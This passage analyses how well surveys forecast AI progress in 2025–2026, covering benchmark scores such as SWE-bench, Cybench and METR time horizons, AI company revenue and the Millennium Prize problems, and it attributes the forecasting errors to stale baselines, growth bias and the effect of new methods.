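That argument is right about the curve's shape but wrong about where 71.7% falls on it, because a logistic curve has already begun to flatten by then. Respondents may also have expected too high a ceiling. Epoch AI has run many models on the benchmark, and 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one of them, slightly less than the median forecast for a single model.

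The starting score of 71.7% was also flawed, because o3 got it by taking the best of five attempts at each problem. Binksmith and colleagues don't accept this method because a working programmer can't check five attempts against the hidden tests. The best valid score in December 2024 was 62%. The forecast rise from 71.7% to 88% is a gain of about 1.06 in log-odds, and the same gain from 62% leads to about 83%, close to the actual 80.9%. So the respondents judged the pace fairly well, and much of their overshoot may have come from a starting score that was 10 points too high.

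The median for this forecast was too high, even though some respondents started from an outdated 55%, which would have made the forecast too low. Treating the growth in computing power as linear would also have made it too low.

### Cybench and the missing trend

Among the benchmarks, the forecast for Cybench was furthest off, at 20 percentage points too low, or about eight of the test's 40 tasks. The tasks range in difficulty from one that the fastest human team solved in 2 minutes to one that took the fastest team almost 25 hours.

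A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. In Epoch AI's reading, many didn't extend the trend and instead referred to how hard the tasks were. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking would draw scrutiny. The first reason sounds like anchoring on difficulty. The second is a guess about public relations that would lower the forecast even of someone who expected the models to solve every task.

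Respondents also had an outdated score here. The 35% was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, but the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, which Binksmith and colleagues didn't know at the time. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding the same gain to 45% would have produced a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

That leaves about 10 points to be explained by difficulty, suspicion of the companies and anything else, including growth bias. Forecasters can't have anchored very strongly on the displayed score, because their median forecast was 27 points above it. Leading models have since solved 93% of the tasks, according to VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*.

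### Revenue: $16 billion forecast, $30.4 billion reached

Respondents also forecast the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. This forecast is the survey's best test of growth bias because revenue has compounded. Epoch AI fitted exponential curves to OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue after each company passed $1 billion, and the curves accounted for at least 98% of the variation.

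The median revenue forecast was $16 billion, and actual revenue was $30.4 billion. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of those ranges contained the actual revenue, compared with 70% to 87% for the benchmarks.

Binksmith and colleagues had shown respondents these figures:

- OpenAI's annualized revenue was $1.6 billion in December 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024.
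- Anthropic's was $0.1 billion in September 2023 and on course for $1 billion by the end of 2024.
- xAI's was $0.1 billion in November 2024.

The latest revenue figures add up to $4.7 billion. Someone who extended each company's revenue in a straight line to December 2025 would have predicted about $9 billion. The median forecast was far above that, so the typical respondent didn't extrapolate linearly.

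Compounding each company's revenue separately, from the date of its last figure, would have given a prediction of about $25 billion. A simpler calculation gives the respondents' actual median. OpenAI's revenue had grown 2.25-fold in eight months, which is 3.4-fold a year, and 3.4 times $4.7 billion is $16 billion. There is no proof that respondents did this, but a person could reach the median this way without misunderstanding compounding.

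Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, did something similar. She predicted about $17 billion, and writes on Planned Obsolescence that she must have multiplied the supplied baseline by a plausible growth factor. She had also misread the question as being about total revenue for the year, but this made no difference because the baseline was already annualized.

The baseline was out of date because OpenAI's figure was from August. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's revenue was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's at $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. Many respondents mentioned growth of two to three times a year in their written rationales. The table applies different growth rates to the old baseline and the corrected one.

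| Baseline | Growth in 2025 | Revenue at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $4.7 billion | 3.4 times (implied by the median) | $16 billion |
| $6.4 billion | 2 times | $12.8 billion |
| $6.4 billion | 3 times | $19.2 billion |
| $6.4 billion | 3.4 times | $21.8 billion |
| $6.4 billion | 4.8 times (actual) | $30.4 billion |

Even with the right baseline and the top of their own range, then, respondents would have been $11 billion short.

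The outcome was 1.9 times the median forecast. The old baseline accounts for a factor of 1.36 and the low growth rate for a factor of 1.40, so each caused about half of the error. Linearization in the strict sense caused none of the median's error, though some individual forecasters may well have linearized.

The trend visible at the time doesn't suggest that a milder growth bias made the forecast growth rate too low. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. The median respondent forecast 3.4-fold growth, a little above the trend at the time, but didn't anticipate that growth would speed up.

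Part of the speed-up was predictable, though. When two quantities grow exponentially at different rates, the growth rate of their sum rises, because the faster one makes up more and more of the total. Anthropic had been growing more than sixfold a year, on the figures respondents saw. Applying each company's own rate to the corrected baselines gives about $24 billion, while multiplying the total by a single factor gives $21.8 billion. Using a single factor is a mistake about compounding, somewhat like the one Schonger and Sele's subjects made when compounding was part of a larger problem. This mistake explains only about a third of the growth-rate error. The rest came from both companies growing faster than before.

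Respondents could also have confused annualized revenue with the year's total, which would be lower. Epoch AI doubts this mattered much. Of 33 written rationales, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and two to the full year, and the other 22 were too vague to tell.

On another question, respondents expected far too much growth. They predicted that the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem would rise from under 0.5% to 2%, but it reached only about 0.6%. Epoch AI suspects that people picked a small round number.

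### Who answered, and how few questions there were

People who sign up to forecast AI progress are likely to expect a lot of it. They could therefore have forecast benchmarks well because they were optimistic in a year of fast progress, and their results are weak evidence of how the average AI researcher would have done.

Some evidence within the sample goes against this. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to make higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but they were no more accurate, although they should have been if optimism were enough. Staff of the AI Futures Project, a group known for predicting very rapid progress, placed 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they did especially well on Cybench, where progress exceeded the median forecast, and worst on RE-Bench or SWE-bench Verified, where they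 predicted too much progress.

Forecasters can also overpredict AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the same group published in April 2025, describes a very fast route to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Yet in the scenario the leading AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Since the scenario otherwise predicted too much progress, a general reluctance to predict fast change can't explain why its revenue forecast was too low.

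The small number of questions is a more serious limitation. Four of the eleven were about the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models, for which there is no data series to extrapolate. The five benchmark results are not independent, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. Only one question was about revenue. It covered a single year, and nearly all of the revenue came from OpenAI and Anthropic. With another year's data, the same respondents might have looked well calibrated.

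### The 2026 survey

The second edition closed on 25 January 2026, with questions about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. In one of the new questions, respondents estimate the doubling time of METR's time horizon. This might help them forecast more accurately, since people in laboratory experiments do much better when they see growth expressed as a doubling time.

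It doesn't help everyone. On Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a betting market on the same question, one trader expected the time horizon to rise from just under 5 hours to 19 within the year. The trader worked out that this was about two doublings, but then wondered if it meant a doubling time of less than three months, when it means about six months.

Another question is about the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In January, Cotra published forecasts for this and a few related quantities.

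| Quantity at end of 2026 | Forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 (Cotra), about 172 (Manifold traders) | 174 in November |
| FrontierMath | about 80% (Cotra) | 94% in September |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion (Cotra) | $105 billion in August, without xAI |

The traders' figure is the midpoint of the odds early in the year on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* Cotra's forecast of 169 is close to a straight-line extrapolation, since the index stood at 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year.

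Cotra also based the FrontierMath forecast on the index. A model scoring 169 on the index should solve about 85% of the problems, and Cotra subtracted a few points because scores tend to rise more slowly near the ceiling. Extrapolating from the benchmark's own scores would have been much less accurate. The score was 24% at the end of 2024 and 40.7% a year later, so a straight line gives 57% at the end of 2026 and a logistic curve gives 60%. Using the logistic curve would have raised the forecast by only 3 points, but by September the actual score was already more than 30 points above the straight-line forecast.

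One forecaster admits to something like linearization. Todd, who follows AI for a living and writes about forecasting it, predicted in August 2025 that scores on FrontierMath would reach 32% by the end of 2026, and they passed that within months. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) attributes such misses partly to not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. This matches the textbook description of exponential growth bias almost exactly. But Todd lists another big reason first. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one.

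Revenue has again grown faster than most people expected. Todd reports that superforecasters had predicted $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Cotra's forecast of $110 billion also looks low, partly because of a slip. Cotra describes it as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion, and a fivefold increase would be over $150 billion. Todd's median of $225 billion may be too high.

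The companies also budgeted for slower growth. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for revenue to grow about 2.2 times in 2026 and Anthropic for at most 4 times. Starting from about $21 billion and $9 billion respectively, that comes to roughly $80 billion combined. Both companies had up-to-date accounts and finance departments that understand compound growth, so they either expected a slowdown or thought it prudent to plan for one.

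That was about right for OpenAI, whose budget implied around $46 billion by the end of the year. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. Nearly all of the surprise came from Anthropic. Even fourfold growth would have taken it to only $36 billion by December, but it had reached $65 billion by the end of July.

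## Forecasts of task length and hard problems, 2025 to 2026

Like revenue, the length of task that AI systems can complete has no ceiling and has grown roughly exponentially, so growth bias should show up in forecasts of it. But task length is much harder to measure than revenue, and people disagree about whether its growth is about to slow.

### How METR measures the time horizon

METR tests AI systems on about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take a person anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the average time skilled professionals needed to complete it, or an estimate where METR has no such times. The professionals were new to the project, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. The AI usually works several times faster.

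Each system attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve for how its success rate falls as tasks get longer:

success rate = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task, and σ converts log-odds into a percentage, as before. METR estimates the other two numbers separately for each system. The first, h, is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, or its 50% time horizon. The second, β, sets how quickly success falls off with length. METR (2026) also derives the horizon at a stricter standard:

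80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For example, if h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, a system succeeds on 82% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is about 1.2 hours.

The estimates for the best systems are very uncertain because METR has few long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If METR leaves out the 15% of tasks that are public, the estimate drops to about 7 hours. The estimate can also fall when the model's score improves. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and if METR counts all its attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its horizon falls from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

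The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If every task really took people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would be half as long and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. (An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would still distort the trend, and METR suspects that most of its longest tasks are shorter than it estimated.)

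Multiplying task length by the same factor may also not raise difficulty by the same amount each time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalyses 228 of the tasks and finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### A trend that keeps getting steeper

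METR introduced the 50% time horizon in March 2025, when it had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days (4.4 months) in 2025.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR had to add much longer tasks to measure this because its previous set was unreliable above 16 hours. Most of the human times for the new set are estimates.

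A separate benchmark shows a similar trend with less acceleration. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates that task length on a set of machine learning problems rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months.

In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about 5 hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which would give just under 20 hours, and that she added a few hours in case the trend had sped up. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. Her 80th percentile for December was 40 hours, a working week, and GPT-6 Astra reached that in the autumn.

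Cotra's forecast fell short because the old doubling time no longer held. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a task length of 5 hours grows to about 50 hours in a year.

### Has the growth begun to slow?

The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data in February 2026 is steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. METR objected to fitting such a curve because it saw no sign of slowing, and because the early part of a logistic curve looks so much like an exponential that tiny changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling.

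The second objection is easy to check. A logistic curve at 10% of its ceiling is 10% below the exponential curve it initially followed, and at half its ceiling it is 50% below. METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so a slowdown would be hard to see until the horizon was about halfway to its limit. This is also a reason to doubt confident claims that no limit is near.

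Ge and colleagues' simple S-curve failed quickly. GPT-5 came out two months after the curve's midpoint and had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so a curve that passes close to GPT-5 has to level off at around five hours or less. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and its entire 95% interval was above five hours.

Their model, which multiplies the curves of several technologies, is harder to dismiss. In the fitted version, the curve for the underlying language model reached its midpoint in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning was projected to reach its midpoint in June 2026. The model stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. But if Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February and GPT-6 Astra had one of about 40 hours in September, the horizon doubled roughly every four months, with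 no sign of flattening.

Ge and colleagues had predicted a plateau only if no new breakthrough arrived, so they could reply that one did. That condition makes the theory hard to refute, because people can nearly always point to some invention afterwards as the breakthrough.

Another criticism is that METR's trend overstates the length of the tasks AI can complete in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates extrapolated from METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, Naam puts the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, and the extrapolated estimates are 33 and 41 times as long. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. This gap matters a great deal for predicting AI's effects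 on jobs, but forecasters who are asked only about METR's measure don't need to account for it.

### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026 and for eight hours

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked a large panel for that prediction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how 339 experts answer new questions about AI every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The panel uses "expert" broadly. Of the 277 experts who answered its second survey, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 did research at policy think tanks.

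The survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026 asked participants to predict METR's longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 and the year in which it would first reach eight hours. The horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median answers, and the middle columns below show what the 2026 answers imply.

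| Group | End of 2026 | Implied doubling time | 8 hours if doubling continues | 8 hours on a straight line | Median year given for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | September 2027 | September 2028 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | September 2027 | July 2028 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | December 2027 | April 2029 | 2037 |

The experts forecast that the horizon would grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, or 1.18 doublings, in the 8.4 months between the survey's opening and the end of the year. That is one doubling every 7.1 months. At that rate, going from 3.4 to 8 hours would take another 1.23 doublings, or about nine months. If the horizon instead grew linearly, by 1.9 hours every 8.4 months, the remaining 4.6 hours would take 20 months.

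The short-term forecasts look exponential. A doubling time of seven months is METR's original long-run figure, and the experts and superforecasters may simply have applied it. Someone who took the gain of the previous 8.4 months and added it again would have predicted 3 hours at most, because the horizon can't have grown by more than its current 1.5 hours. (A line through only the last month of a trend that doubles every 4.4 months would be steeper and reach about 3.3 hours, so the answers don't rule out linear thinking completely.)

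A new result overtook the forecasts for 2026 while people were still answering. On 8 May, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, more than double the previous record. At a doubling time of 7.1 months, the record would have reached that level in early December, and at the faster doubling time of 4.4 months, in September. No smooth curve through the earlier results would have predicted it in May.

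### Slower than a straight line

All three groups gave a later date for eight-hour tasks than exponential growth implies, which growth bias would explain. The superforecasters' date, 2028, matches the straight-line projection. But a forecaster who understands compounding could also give that date if they expected the doubling time to lengthen from 7 months to between one and two years.

The experts' forecast of 2030 for an eight-hour horizon is later than the straight line implies. If the horizon is 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and reaches 8 hours only at the end of 2030, it doubles once every 39 months. An expert who gave both answers either expects the doubling time to jump abruptly from seven months to more than three years, or reasoned differently about the two questions. The first question is easy to answer by extending a chart. People may have answered the second by asking themselves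 when AI could do a day's work, since eight hours is a full working day, and that is closer to a judgment of difficulty. Some may also have doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to measure an eight-hour horizon.

The combination may not describe anyone's view, however. For a single careful forecaster the two answers have to fit together, because the year by which eight hours becomes 50% likely is the year in which their median forecast passes eight hours. The medians of a group don't have to fit. Consider three invented forecasters:

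| | End of 2026 | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 2.5 hours | 2030 |
| Second forecaster | 3.4 hours | 2027 |
| Third forecaster | 5 hours | 2033 |
| Median | 3.4 hours | 2030 |

The first forecaster expects slow growth throughout, the second expects steady doubling, and the third expects a big gain this year followed by a long pause. Their median forecasts, 3.4 hours and 2030, match those of the real experts, though none of the three predicted both. The institute asked the same experts both questions, so it could settle the matter by comparing each expert's two answers.

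The superforecasters expected task length to reach eight hours two years earlier than the experts did, whereas in the 2022 tournament the experts had expected faster progress on AI. If knowledge of the field led to higher forecasts, the experts should have expected faster progress both times. This is a weak test, though, because many of the panel's experts were economists and policy researchers.

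AI systems may already have reached an 80% time horizon of eight hours. Naam's comparison implies an extrapolated horizon of about nine hours for the OpenAI system (33 × 16 minutes) and six for Google's. These figures are converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they are less reliable than a measurement by METR. If they are roughly right, even the forecaster who used the experts' own doubling time to project eight hours by September 2027 was about a year too late.

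### Five problems out of fifteen

The panel also forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of very difficult programming problems. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites this as evidence that experts substantially underestimate AI progress.

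A reader commenting on that article noted that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five. When the panel was asked, the best four models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved only two that no model had solved before.

With only 15 problems, chance can raise the best score a lot. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run will solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20. If ten equally good models take the test and their results are independent, the chance that at least one solves five or more is about 39%. Because the question asks for the best score, it can't resolve below 33% now, even if every model does worse on later sets of problems. GPT-5.2's long-run score is probably above the 14% the experts expected, but one set of 15 problems is weak evidence that AI had made five years of progress in a few weeks.

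The forecasts themselves have the same shape as those for task length. One problem out of 15 is a score of 6.7%, so the experts expected a gain of about 7 points in the first year. The same gain every year would lead to 43% by the end of 2030, and a logistic curve would lead to 81%. Their 33% is below both. Here too, the medians suggest that experts expected progress to slow down, and linearization on its own would have produced a higher forecast. (They also disagreed widely. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.)

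### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven mathematics problems, called the Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians had solved only one when the panel's second survey ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked for the probability that AI would solve another or substantially assist in solving it. The experts gave 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, as Bazir reports on the website Aigazine.

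On 8 September 2026, about a year after the forecast, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster dispute the credit for the Navier–Stokes method, but the dispute doesn't affect the forecast, which required only substantial assistance from AI.

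If the experts' 20% is spread evenly up to the end of 2030, it comes to about 4% for the first year, which is a large miss for one question. The forecast was still more optimistic than that of AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey two years earlier, who expected such a problem to take 27 years to solve.

As with the Olympiad gold medal, nobody had a series of past scores to extend. A forecaster could have tried to build one from METR's time horizon, but doing so shows that growth bias has little to do with the result. Suppose that a Millennium problem would take one mathematician 20 years, or 40,000 working hours. In August 2025 the best horizon was about 2.3 hours, so AI needed 14 more doublings. The horizon would reach 40,000 hours in late 2030 if it doubled every 4.4 months, and in late 2033 if it doubled every seven months. If it instead grew each year by the same number of hours as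 in the past year, it would take more than 17,000 years.

The experts were evidently not thinking in that last way. Their forecast is fairly close to what a person would get by compounding correctly, and that person would also have been surprised in September 2026. (The 20 years are invented, but even with only two years of work the faster trend gives the middle of 2029.)

The calculation has two errors, and neither involves compounding. A time horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, but solving a famous problem for the first time takes only one success. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a β of 0.6, METR's formula gives a success rate of 1.6% on a 40,000-hour task. The formula can't be trusted this far from the tasks METR has tested, but it illustrates why a first success can come years before the horizon reaches the problem's length, especially if a company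 tries many problems or makes many attempts at one.

The second mistake is to imagine one system working alone. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do about 100 years of continuous work. To predict the result in 2025, a forecaster would have had to foresee that agents could work together at that scale and that a company would spend that much on a single problem. The result was therefore a jump caused by a new method, which could also explain why two of the six remaining problems were solved within three months of each other.

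Perceived difficulty probably lowered the forecasts too, since the best mathematicians had failed to solve these problems. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, a task that people find much more ordinary and that is part of its staff's daily work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the models' designs useful. A forecaster who ranked tasks by how hard they are for people would have expected AI to design a usable evaluation long before it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.
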